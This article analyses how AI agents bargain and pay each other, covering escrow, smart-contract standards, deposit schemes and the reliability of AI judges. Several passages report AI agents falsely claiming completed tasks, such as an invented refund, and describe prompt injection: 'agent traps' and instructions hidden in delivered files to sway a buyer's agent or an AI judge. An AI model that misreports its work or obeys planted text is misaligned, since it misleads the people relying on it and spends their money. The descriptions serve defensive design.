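# Trusted mediators, escrow and smart contracts for bargaining between AI agents

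## What goes wrong when two AI agents trade without a third party

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions of its own, such as searching, writing code, sending messages and, increasingly, spending money. The person or company it acts for is its principal. When one principal's agent buys from another's, neither agent can inspect the other's code or motives, and each may gain by cheating. Human strangers face the same problem and often solve it with a third party they both trust, such as a bank that holds the payment or a court that hears the dispute. Payment companies, blockchain developers and game theorists are now working out an equivalent for agents.

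Trade between AI agents is recent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, predicted that without deliberate design, a vast economy of agents trading with each other would emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. In one of its scenarios, two personal AI assistants compete for the same holiday accommodation until one accepts a payment to give way. Large payment companies moved into this market within the year. In June 2026, Mastercard launched a service that lets agents complete transactions among themselves (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026). The company had in mind agents that continuously buy services from one another, some for fractions of a cent (Adebayo, *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?*, 2026). By October, its head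 of product was describing "a bit of a turning point" and crediting mass-market personal agents such as Meta's Muse (Roberts, *AI agents are shopping like never before*, 2026). Roberts expects agents to haggle over whether a piece of data should cost 50 or 75 cents.

Suppose a buyer's agent needs a dataset cleaned of duplicates and wrong labels. A clean copy is worth 180 to the buyer (the unit could be cents or thousands of dollars). The work costs the seller's agent 60, and the two agree on a price of 100. If both keep their word, the buyer gains 80 and the seller 40, for a total gain of 120. Three separate problems can prevent this trade.

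### Who performs first

If the buyer pays first, the seller can keep the 100 and skip the work, gaining 100 instead of the 40 it would have gained by doing the work. If the seller delivers first, the buyer can keep both the file and its money, gaining 180 instead of 80, while the seller loses 60. The agents lack a means of commitment, meaning a way to make a binding choice in advance. Each can promise to perform, but whichever acts second gains more by breaking its promise.

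The problem is easiest to see when both agents must act at the same time, neither seeing what the other does. Each cell below shows the buyer's gain first and the seller's second.

| | Seller delivers | Seller does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 80, 40 | −100, 100 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | 180, −60 | 0, 0 |

The buyer does better by not paying, whether the seller delivers (180 against 80) or not (0 against −100). Not paying is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is at least as good as any other whatever the other side does. Not delivering is dominant for the seller, who gets 100 rather than 40 if the buyer pays, and 0 rather than −60 if the buyer doesn't. Two agents that reason this way don't trade, and each gets 0.

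Game theorists know this structure as the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, where they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom can go free by confessing against the other. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use a standard version to test language models:

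| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so both prefer mutual cooperation. But each gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, and current models do defect when nothing is added to the game. Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0 if both were defecting, but rises from 2 to 3 if both were cooperating.

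A simple exchange can have the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one. Each can hand over a cap or keep it, and each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does. The entry concludes that any market for mutually beneficial exchange "will need to overcome the dilemma or avoid it". It also notes that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. Knowing more about the other agent's motives would therefore not be enough to make the dataset trade work, because a buyer that was certain of delivery would still gain 100 by not paying.

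In practice, one agent usually moves before the other. A buyer that pays first would pay a seller it could rely on, because 80 is better than 0. But it can work out that the seller will do best by keeping the money, so it does not pay. Tewolde and colleagues include a similar game, in which one player can invest and the other can share the returns. If the second player shares, the first earns 10 by investing and 6 by not investing. But once the first player has invested, the second earns 20 by keeping everything and only 10 by sharing. The first player foresees this and does not invest, so both finish with 4 instead of 10.

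Cutting the job into ten parts and paying 10 for each reduces what either side can lose, but whoever moves second in the last part can still walk away and lose nothing by it. The other agent expects this and drops out of the last part. The ninth part then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it and every earlier part, so the agents never trade at all. People do not behave like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions early informal experiments by Howard Raiffa in which neither trained nor untrained players followed the backward reasoning. The argument also only works if the agents know when their dealings will end. If they may always meet again, future business gives each a reason to keep its side of the deal, provided that each can recognise the other.

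### What was delivered

Suppose the seller does send a file. A badly cleaned dataset looks much like a well cleaned one, so the seller could skip the careful work, run a crude script at a cost of 10, and keep 90 instead of 40. The buyer's agent can check a sample, but some errors will show up only weeks later, when a model trained on the data performs badly.

The buyer can also cheat. After receiving a good file, it can claim the work is poor and refuse to pay. Its offer to return the file means little, because it can keep a copy. Letting the buyer inspect the whole file before paying does not help either, because the buyer then has the file without having paid for it.

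Verification is a problem because even when both agents know the truth, an outsider who arrives later finds a file and two conflicting accounts. A promise to "pay 100 if the data is clean" can't be enforced unless someone can establish whether the data is clean. Some goods are easy to verify. If the buyer orders an existing file and already knows its hash (a short code computed from the contents, which changes if the contents change), a program can check the delivery instantly. The buyer can still refuse to pay, so the check does nothing to solve the commitment problem. No such check exists for most work that one agent would hire another to do.

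### Limits that each side hides

The example assumed a price of 100, but two real agents would have to bargain over it. Any price between 60 and 180 leaves both of them better off. The buyer's 180 and the seller's 60 are private information, and each side has good reason not to reveal its own figure. A seller that learned of the 180, for example, could hold out for 175.

The buyer's agent says it cannot go above 90, and the seller's agent says its costs are 110. If both stick to these claims, they part without a deal, although a deal would have given them 120 to share. This loss would occur even if both agents were certain to honor any deal they made and a perfect inspector could check the file.

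Tomašev and colleagues warn that negotiating agents may reveal their users' preferences and budgets to someone who will exploit them. They also cite early studies in which the more capable agent got the better deal for its user. If this finding holds, users with weaker agents face more risk in open bargaining than users with stronger ones.

### How agents differ from human traders

People trade with strangers every day despite these problems, largely because they can sue someone who cheats them or ruin that person's reputation, but both remedies are weaker against an AI agent.

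An AI agent cannot be sued or made to testify, as *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) points out, and switching it off compensates nobody. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that, in the group's view, the people and businesses involved can still be liable. *The Agent Economy* concludes that agents need blockchains to enforce their deals. That goes too far for an agent with a known company behind it, because the other side can pursue the company. The argument is stronger when no one can find the principal. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses the extreme case, an "orphan" AI whose human guardian has disappeared. Even when the principal can be found, it makes no sense to go to court over a deal worth 27 cents.

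Reputation does little to deter cheating when an agent can easily replace its name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can cheat once, drop its identity and return under a new one. Its reputation consists of how good its record is and how much evidence supports it, and both bring in business. The agent compares the future income from its name with what it would gain by cheating now, minus the cost of starting again. In the dataset trade, a seller that takes a prepayment and vanishes gets 60 more than it would have earned honestly. It loses 40 for each sale its new identity misses before buyers trust it again, so cheating is profitable if it misses one sale but not if it misses two. A good reputation also increases the temptation to cheat, because buyers entrust more money to a seller with a long clean record.

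An operator can fake a good reputation by running many agents that pose as strangers and praise one another, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Websites can defend against human versions of this attack by asking for proof that each account belongs to a different person. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), that defence does not work for agents, because an agent has no body to check and costs almost nothing to copy. An operator can also replace the model behind an identity, which *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists among the ways to dodge a reputation system. The buyer then relies on the track record of a different model.

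Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to make thousands of decisions in an instant, too many for a person to approve one by one. They compare this to the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms are thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. An agent with flawed judgement could keep trusting dishonest sellers across hundreds of trades before its principal looks at the account, whereas a human buyer would become wary after losing one payment.

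Text that an agent reads can redirect it. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "agent traps" for web pages or other inputs crafted to make an agent leave its instructions, reveal secrets or spend money. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that ordinary negotiation messages can also exploit a language model's biases, for instance with an extreme opening figure that pulls later offers towards it. In the dataset trade, the buyer's agent reads the delivered file, so a dishonest seller could hide a line in it that tells the agent to record the work as complete.

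### What a third party can do, and what it can be

A third party can hold the buyer's payment of 100 until the agreed conditions are met, so that neither side has to perform on trust. This arrangement is called escrow. A third party can also serve as an evaluator, with the authority to declare that the work arrived and release the money, or as an arbiter, who decides the dispute if one side challenges the outcome. A mediator goes further and chooses actions for the agents or passes information between them. For example, the buyer could tell the mediator in confidence that it would pay up to 180, and the seller that it would accept as little as 60. The mediator could then tell them only that a deal is possible, although each agent would still need an incentive to tell the mediator the truth.

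Four kinds of body can do these jobs, alone or together. A company holds the money, applies its own terms, and can shut out an account that breaks them. A court hears evidence and orders a person or business to pay, and the state can enforce the order.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. It holds and moves funds by fixed rules that its author cannot override unless the code allows it. Xu gives the simplest case, in which one agent deposits a payment, another submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished a computation, and the program checks the proof and releases the money. Xu describes such a contract as agreement, escrow agent and court in one. That description is fair for a computation that comes with a proof, but a cleaned dataset has no such proof, so someone outside the program still has to judge whether the work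 is good.

Standards for payment and escrow between agents also appeared at different times. Gatta and colleagues date x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things over the web, to May 2025, and the proposal of a standard escrow for agents on the Ethereum blockchain to February 2026. Agents therefore had a common way to pay one another for nine months before Ethereum's developers proposed a standard for holding those payments in escrow.

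A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running and prevents even the machine's owner from reading or altering the program or its data. The processor signs a statement containing the program's hash, which an outsider compares with the hash of the code it expects. A buyer and a seller could therefore agree on a mediator's code, check that the TEE is running exactly that code, and only then send it their secret limits. The check does not assess the program's quality, so they could verify the code and still be using a biased evaluator.

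## Escrow that holds payment until delivery

Without a third party, a buyer and a seller cannot guarantee that either both get what they want or neither does. This holds even if they encrypt the file and the payment and then swap the keys in small steps. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi proved the impossibility in 1980 for two parties signing a contract, and Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved it in 1999 for exchanges in general.

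Before the first message, the buyer cannot open the file and the seller cannot collect the money. After the last message, both can. Each message adds only to what its recipient has, so one message must be the first to give one side everything it needs while the other side still lacks something. Its recipient can stop there. Adding confirmations or further rounds only moves the point at which one side can gain by stopping. The result applies to deterministic protocols, as *Fair Exchange in Strand Spaces* (2009) specifies. Protocols that use random choices can make a cheat unlikely to stop at the right moment, but they need many more messages and never bring the chance to zero.

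A third party can easily solve this problem by collecting both sides' parts of the exchange and passing them on once it has both. This is foolproof, according to *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024), but the third party has to work on every exchange. In an "optimistic" protocol, the two sides deal directly, and an agent that has sent its part and received nothing alerts the third party, who makes the other side comply. If most traders are honest, the third party rarely has to act. But it needs enough leverage to force compliance, and it has none over a seller that can abandon its identity and disappear. Escrow creates that leverage by taking the buyer's money before either side performs.

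### A job under ERC-8183

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the draft escrow standard for agents on Ethereum. It defines a "job" that moves through a few states and sets strict rules about who can move it.

| State | Where the money is | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Open | With the buyer | Buyer or seller sets the price; buyer pays it in or cancels |
| Funded | In the contract | Seller submits work; evaluator can reject; after the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund |
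| Submitted | In the contract | Evaluator approves or rejects; after the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund |
| Completed | With the seller, minus any fee | Nobody |
| Rejected | Back with the buyer | Nobody |
| Expired | Back with the buyer | Nobody |

For the dataset trade, the buyer's agent creates a job with a description, a deadline and the address of an evaluator, and deposits 100. The seller cleans the data and submits a 32-byte reference to the result, such as its hash. The file is sent separately. If the evaluator approves, the contract pays the seller, and the gains are 80 and 40, as in an honest trade. If the seller instead runs the crude script for 10, a competent evaluator rejects the result, and the seller is not paid and loses the 10. So the seller earns more from careful work than from cheating, provided the evaluator always answers and is always right.

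If the evaluator does nothing, perhaps because it has crashed or run out of money for transaction fees, anyone can trigger the refund once the deadline passes. The seller then loses the 60 it spent on the work, and a buyer that already has a readable copy of the file gains 180 without paying. A seller that does the work well gains 40 if the evaluator approves and loses 60 otherwise, so it should take the job only if it thinks the chance of approval is above 60 percent. The rules allow the evaluator to approve after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund yet, so the outcome then depends on whether the approval or the refund is processed first.

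ERC-8183 also lets the buyer name itself as the evaluator, so it can reject the job before or after the seller submits. Once it has the file, it gains 180 by rejecting and 80 by approving, the same as in the trade with no third party. The seller has learned only that the buyer had 100 to spend. Naming an independent outsider fixes this, but the buyer chooses the evaluator, and Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious one can approve or reject as it likes. They suggest reputation or stakes for valuable jobs. The standard provides no way to appeal a rejection or an expiry.

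A subtler way for a dishonest buyer to cheat is to attach a hostile "hook" when it creates the job. A hook is an extra contract that runs before and after most steps and can block them. Hooks have good uses, such as checking that a seller signed its winning bid, but a hostile one could block the evaluator's approval until the deadline. The refund would then go through, because Crapis and colleagues deliberately prevented hooks from blocking refunds. They advise buyers to audit the hooks they use, but to guard against this attack, the seller needs to audit the hook before it starts work.

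In one of their own examples, the escrow leaves the buyer's capital unprotected. A buyer hires an agent to convert one currency token into another. The contract holds the agent's fee, but the hook sends the capital straight to the agent, which must deposit the converted tokens before it can submit. Nothing in the described steps returns the capital if the agent never submits. An agent hired to convert 1,000 for a fee of 5 could keep the 1,000 and lose only the fee.

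The draft's sample code differs from its rules in ways that matter to both sides. The rules require the buyer to state the price it expects when it pays in, so that nobody can change the price at the last second. The main sample contract omits this check and lets the seller alone set the price, so a seller could raise it just before the payment lands, up to whatever the buyer has authorised the contract to take. The sample also lets an administrator replace the whole program while it holds other people's money, and raise the fees on a completed job to as much as the full price. Anyone who deploys the code can remove these powers, so an agent has to read the deployed program to know whether its counterparty's escrow is safe.

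### Deposits from both sides

For some goods, the contract can replace the evaluator. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes an escrow in which both sides post a deposit and a program settles complaints by checking a hash. Suppose the seller already has a finished dataset, so sending it costs nothing, and the buyer knows the hash of the right file. The price is still 100 and the value 180. Each side deposits 50.

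1. The seller publishes a contract containing the price and the hash, and pays in its deposit.
2. The buyer pays in 150, which is the price plus its own deposit.
3. The seller signs the file together with the contract's number, encrypts the result so that only the buyer can open it, and sends it directly.
4. The buyer opens the file and compares its hash with the known one. It then accepts, or complains and forwards the signed message to the contract as evidence.
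5. If the buyer accepts, the seller gets the price and both get their deposits back. If it complains, the contract hashes the file. A mismatch costs the seller its deposit, and the buyer gets its 150 back. A match costs the buyer its deposit, and the seller still gets paid.

The seller could also send junk that nobody can decrypt, or the buyer could send junk to the contract. The contract cannot distinguish these cases, so it destroys both deposits and the payment. If the buyer never responds, all the money stays locked. The table gives the buyer's gain first and the seller's second.

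| Buyer's response | Right file | Wrong file, signed | Undecryptable junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 80, 100 | −100, 100 | −100, 100 |
| Complains and forwards what it got | 30, 100 | 0, −50 | −150, −50 |
| Complains with a message from another sale | 30, 100 | −150, 100 | −150, 100 |
| Complains with junk of its own | 30, −50 | −150, −50 | −150, −50 |
| Does not respond | 30, −50 | −150, −50 | −150, −50 |

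Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side's choice is the best available at every point the game could reach, so neither side relies on a threat it would not carry out. It can be found by working backward from the last move. A buyer that holds the right file does best by accepting, which leaves it with 80 instead of 30. A buyer that holds a signed wrong file does best by complaining, which brings it back to 0. The seller can foresee both responses and expects 100 from sending the right file and −50 from sending the wrong one, so it sends the right file and the buyer accepts. If the seller can only choose between the right file and a signed wrong one, honesty is the only subgame-perfect outcome for any deposits above zero.

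The proof has a gap in the case where the seller sends junk. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari assume that the buyer forwards the junk to the contract, which costs the seller 50. But forwarding it costs the buyer 150, and accepting it costs only 100. The contract allows the buyer to accept junk, although their list of moves leaves this out. A buyer that cares only about money would accept, and the seller would earn 100, the same as for the right file. If the right file costs anything to produce, junk earns more. A buyer willing to lose another 50 to punish the seller would deter it, but they exclude such buyers from their analysis. The larger deposits they recommend for extra safety make the problem worse. With deposits of 500 a side, complaining about junk costs the buyer 600, while accepting it still costs 100. The proof also assumes that neither side has already used a second contract to bind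 itself to a threat.

The contract acts as the third party because it holds the money and rules on complaints. The scheme is therefore consistent with the impossibility proof, even though it is described as involving no third party.

### What a program can check

The two-deposit contract needs a good that exists before the sale and a hash that the buyer gets from a source it trusts. If the hash comes from the seller, it proves only that the file is the one the seller promised, and that file may be worthless. Model weights, published datasets and software releases can meet these conditions if a trusted publisher lists their hashes. A digital key can also meet them. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari suggest selling physical goods in a locked box whose key has a known hash, though someone must first check that the goods are in the box.

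Programs can check some made-to-order work too. A contract can check directly whether tokens have arrived at an address. ERC-8183 allows the evaluator to be a contract that verifies a zero-knowledge proof, a short proof that shows a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. Programs can also check answers that are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as the factors of a large number or a theorem's proof in a formal language.

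Nobody can know the hash of the cleaned dataset before the seller has cleaned it. A program can count the remaining exact duplicates, but deciding whether a photograph labelled "wolf" shows a wolf or a husky takes judgement. If the contract paid on the duplicate count alone, the seller would remove the duplicates and leave the labels uncorrected. Research reports, translations, designs and most software also have only some features that a program can test.

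### How agents pay today

Most automated payments use no escrow. Under the x402 payment protocol, the buyer's software requests something from a website, and the site replies with a price and the web's code 402, "Payment Required". The software signs a payment and repeats the request. A service called a facilitator checks the signature and sends the payment to a blockchain. In the basic version, the buyer cannot reverse the payment (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, 2026). A refund is a separate payment that the seller can choose not to make. The buyer therefore still has to pay before the seller delivers.

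The sums are small enough that few buyers need to care whether escrow protects them. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted over 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that the crypto company Coinbase incubated, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that more than 87 percent were for less than 10 cents. After adjustments, Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* counts about $15.0 million across 109.6 million transactions, an average of about 14 cents.

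It is much less clear how many of these payments come from AI agents, because a simple script leaves the same trace on the blockchain. *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge's (2026) analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, found $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 settlements across three blockchains. Removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.62 million, about half the total. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of that looked like it came from agents, which is roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million in well over a year. Hodge acknowledges that the test misses agents that buy one service repeatedly, because it treats a payer that always sends the same amount as a script. Even so, the 198.9 million settlements are better evidence of automated payment in general than of agents trading.

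Larger purchases need a way to hold money and give it back. Card networks have long done this in two steps. They authorise a payment, which reserves the money, and capture it later, when the merchant has something to deliver. In 2025 Coinbase and the e-commerce company Shopify brought these steps to blockchains in the Commerce Payments Protocol. Mohammadkhani and colleagues list its six operations:

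- authorise: move the buyer's money into escrow for a limited time
- capture: pay the seller from the escrow
- charge: do both at once
- void: cancel the hold
- reclaim: let the buyer take back an expired hold without anyone's permission
- refund: return money after capture, until a set date

An "operator", usually a payment company, decides when to capture or void.

The Agentic Settlement Protocol, a draft from the company XDC AI dated August 2026, specifies how to use such an escrow when the seller has its own booking or order system. The escrow and the seller's system run on separate clocks, so a hotel might confirm a room just when the buyer can reclaim the money, and give away the room without being paid. The protocol therefore sets three deadlines in a fixed order. If the hotel holds the room until 18:00, the escrow might expire at 17:59 and the hotel would have to confirm by 17:54.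 The gap between confirmation and expiry gives the operator time to send the capture and the blockchain time to include and finalise it, and allows for differences between the clocks. The contract refuses a capture if the hotel confirmed late. If the hotel confirms on time but the operator is too slow, the operator has to pay the hotel from its own funds.

The protocol also requires each offer to state whose confirmation triggers payment. A result that the blockchain can verify needs no challenge period. For a shipped order or a flight, the operator's software signs a record of what the seller's system reported, the seller gets paid, and the buyer has around 24 hours to challenge. Where only the seller can vouch for the work, as with a repair visit, the buyer has around 72 hours. This is the optimistic idea again, since an arbiter acts only if someone complains. Mohammadkhani and colleagues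 acknowledge that the signed record proves only that the operator's software claimed delivery at a certain time, not that delivery happened. Nobody can alter that claim later.

The dataset job would fall under their last category, work whose quality is a matter of opinion. The money stays in escrow until the buyer acknowledges the work or an arbiter rules. If the hold expires first, the money still goes back to the buyer, so a silent buyer or a slow arbiter can leave the seller unpaid, much as in ERC-8183. There are no measurements of the design in real use yet, and XDC AI, which wrote it, would also operate the first version.

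### When escrow costs more than the risk it removes

Escrow adds a cost, which can determine whether it is worth using for a small trade. *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022) points out that none of the fair-exchange protocols it reviews accounts for the cost of involving a third party.

Suppose a buyer thinks that 5 percent of sellers would take a prepayment and deliver nothing. On a price of 100, it would lose an average of 5 by paying first. A perfect escrow would prevent that loss, so it is worth using only if the buyer's share of its cost is less than 5. On a purchase of 10 cents, the expected loss is only half a cent. An ERC-8183 job needs at least five blockchain transactions, to create the job, set the price, pay in, submit and approve, and someone has to pay the evaluator to check the work. If the evaluator is a language model that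 reads the whole delivery, the check could easily cost more than the delivery did. Card payments already have a similar problem. Grigera Naón notes that the processing fee on a payment under 10 cents can exceed the price of the service.

But if the buyer would otherwise refuse to trade, escrow preserves the whole gain of 120 in the dataset example. At a price of 100, the buyer would accept an escrow fee of up to 80, and the seller one of up to 40. Escrow is therefore most useful for large, one-off jobs between strangers, and least useful for cheap purchases that a buyer makes repeatedly. A buyer that pays a data service 5 cents per request risks only 5 cents if its agent notices the first bad answer and stops buying.

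Locking up money is also a cost. The two-deposit contract ties up 200 to trade a file priced at 100, and a seller with a hundred open sales needs 5,000 in deposits. A complaint requires sending the file to the contract, which is expensive for a large dataset. On a public blockchain, this also exposes the file, because the seller's message is signed but not encrypted and anyone can read it. A rival could buy the dataset and then make it public by filing a false complaint, which would cost the rival another 50.

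Spreading a single escrow over many purchases can lower the cost. In x402's batch settlement, the buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller later redeems many vouchers in one transaction. The deposit assures the seller of payment for every voucher the buyer has signed. The buyer gets no refund for a bad answer but can stop signing vouchers.

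## Judging whether the work was done

An escrow contract can hold the 100 for the dataset, but someone still has to decide whether the labels are right. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that when work is hard to verify, the buyer needs either a seller it already trusts or expensive oversight. Any judge, human or AI, will sometimes be wrong, but a deal can still work with a fairly bad judge if both sides have to bet on the verdict.

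### Betting on the verdict

Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, designed an escrow for goods and services that no program can check. For the dataset, it would work like this:

1. The buyer pays the price into the contract and the seller delivers.
2. If the buyer accepts or stays silent, the seller gets the price.
3. If the buyer complains, it has to add a wager. The seller can give in, in which case the buyer gets everything back, or it can match the wager.
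4. If the seller matches it, both sides send evidence to an arbiter. The winner gets the price and its own wager, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

Call the price x, the wager w, and the chance that the arbiter rules for the wrong side g. A seller that cheated and fights the complaint keeps x with probability g and loses w with probability 1 − g. It does better to give in if gx < (1 − g)w, which means w > x·g/(1 − g). An honest seller facing a false complaint has the opposite odds, so it should fight only if (1 − g)x > gw, which means w < x·(1 − g)/g. The wager therefore has to be large enough that a cheat won't risk it and small enough that an honest seller will:

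x·g/(1 − g) < w < x·(1 − g)/g

The lower limit also deters false complaints. A buyer with a good file that complains anyway recovers the price with probability g and otherwise loses its wager, which is the same gamble the cheating seller faces. (Schwartzbach's formula for this case leaves out the file that a losing buyer still has, but correcting it doesn't change the limits.)

Some wager satisfies both limits only if g is below one half. At a price of 100, the numbers are:

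| Arbiter's error rate | Smallest wager | Largest wager | Average loss from lying in a dispute, with a wager of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 1,900 | 90 |
| 0.20 | 25 | 400 | 60 |
| 0.45 | 82 | 122 | 10 |
| 0.50 | none | none | 0 |

Within these limits, honesty is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. A cheating seller would give in and a satisfied buyer would not complain, so the arbiter never has to rule. The last column is x(1 − 2g), Schwartzbach's margin of safety when the wager equals the price. This margin covers lies told during a dispute. It does not cover a seller that does no work and gives in as soon as the buyer complains, and that seller loses only the 40 it would have earned honestly. Transaction fees reduce the margin, which is 6 cents before fees on a 10-cent purchase with g at 0.2.

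Letting the winner take the loser's wager can create any margin the parties want, but the wagers must grow as the arbiter's error rate, g, rises. For a margin of 60, each side must put up 133 when g is 0.2 and 1,050 when g is 0.45. Because the loser's wager goes to the winner, the arbiter needs another source of pay. Schwartzbach also proves that if g is one half or more, no rewards and penalties for winning and losing can make the contract work.

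An arbiter that is right exactly half the time is no better than a coin toss, which two strangers can carry out without a judge or any evidence. The seller commits to a secret bit, the buyer announces a bit, and the seller reveals its own. The result depends on whether the bits match, and a seller that refuses to reveal loses. With a wager of 100, honesty is still an equilibrium, but a weak one, because a seller that delivered nothing expects 0 whether it fights a complaint or gives in. If the buyer thinks the seller will fight, it expects to lose 100 whether it complains or pays, so it may as well pay. This is another equilibrium, in which the seller keeps 100 for no work.

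### Why an AI judge has no fixed error rate

Schwartzbach's g is an upper limit, believed by both sides, on the probability of each kind of mistake. A real judge may be much more likely to accept bad work (probability a) than to reject good work (probability b). By the same reasoning, b must then be below one half and a + b must be below 1. A judge that usually accepts bad work can therefore still support honest trade, but only with a larger wager.

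Current language models need that larger wager when they judge code. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave three models 250 real software problems and the patches (proposed code changes) that 35 AI agents had written for each. The judges read the patches but couldn't run them, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of the projects' own tests. The error rates below are medians across the 35 agents, and the last column applies the formula above.

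| Judge | Accepts failed patches | Rejects working patches | Wager needed at a price of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 22% | 67 to 350 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 10% | 192 to 942 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 13% | 194 to 663 |

The contract fails when GPT-5 mini is the arbiter and the wager is 100. A seller that delivered a bad file gains 32 on average by fighting a complaint. The buyer would lose 132 on average by complaining but only 100 by accepting the file, so it accepts.

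The rates behind these medians also vary widely between sellers. GPT-6 Sol accepted from 2 to 69 percent of failed patches, depending on which agent wrote them, and Gemini accepted from 7.5 to 95 percent. More capable agents wrote more convincing failures. On the same problems, the judges accepted failed patches from the better half of agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the worse half. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of a different agent program. At a 95 percent acceptance rate, a wager would need to exceed 19 times the price before a cheating seller gave in. Nobody has yet reviewed the failed patches by hand, so some may be good ones that the tests wrongly rejected. Correcting for this could lower the acceptance rates, but a fixed share of faulty tests wouldn't explain why the rates rise with the agent's ability.

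Judges do much better when they can see the result. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested how well 30 judges, using screenshots as evidence, could tell whether agents had completed tasks on a phone. The best judge on each of six benchmarks was right 88 to 99 percent of the time. Some of the remaining errors involved changes that never appeared on the screen, such as an item deleted from a database.

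A party that did bad work usually produces much of the evidence about it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that claimed to have done things they had not. One airline agent, for instance, announced a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. Such claims made up 45 to 48 percent of failures in airline and retail tasks. Advani tested whether five models could tell these cases from real successes, measuring how often each model would rate a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and no model scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing language made the models more inclined to believe the task was complete, whether or not it was. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases scored 0.83, although a seller that knew about it could presumably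 choose different words.

These judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the effect may not extend to all kinds of work. When Li showed newer judges the coding agents' own final messages, false acceptance did not rise detectably. Perhaps an agent's claim of success sways a judge less when the judge can also read the code. Advani's result on telecom tasks is more useful for escrow. False claims fell to 3 percent of failures in those tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. This result comes from a single domain, so it is only suggestive, but it favours giving the arbiter its own access to the dataset over relying on the seller's account.

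Bias can also favour the buyer. *CyberJurors* (2026) compared models with 17-member human juries in e-commerce disputes and found that the models predicted too many wins for buyers. In cases that the juries decided by nine votes to eight, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy differed by 66.5 points depending on which side had won. If a judge wrongly rejects good work more than half the time, no wager will both deter false complaints and let an honest seller defend itself.

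Some judges favour text that their own model wrote. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Taking the models' names off the answers removed only about 8 percent of the bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, found no such preference in three model families, and Li found that a Claude judge was somewhat easier on Claude's failed web tasks while a Llama judge was harder on Llama's. The effect seems to depend on the model and the task. But a seller that knows which model will judge its work can write with the same one, and little stops it from testing whether this helps.

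Delivered work can also contain hidden instructions to the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), the effect of such text on AI reviewers of scientific papers ranged from slight to almost decisive. If a seller can reliably sway the judge this way, the judge's a is close to 1, however well the judge scored on ordinary work.

### What a panel adds

If three independent arbiters each err 20 percent of the time, the chance that at least two err on the same case and produce a wrong majority is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 percent. For the dataset, this panel would widen the range for the wager from 25–400 to about 12–862 and raise the cost of lying from 60 to 79. Three copies of one model that always agree would still be wrong 20 percent of the time and would cost three times as much as one copy. Voting also increases the error rate when independent judges are each wrong more than half the time.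 For example, three that each accept 66 percent of failed patches would accept 73 percent by majority.

Different models' errors are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, counting the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent.

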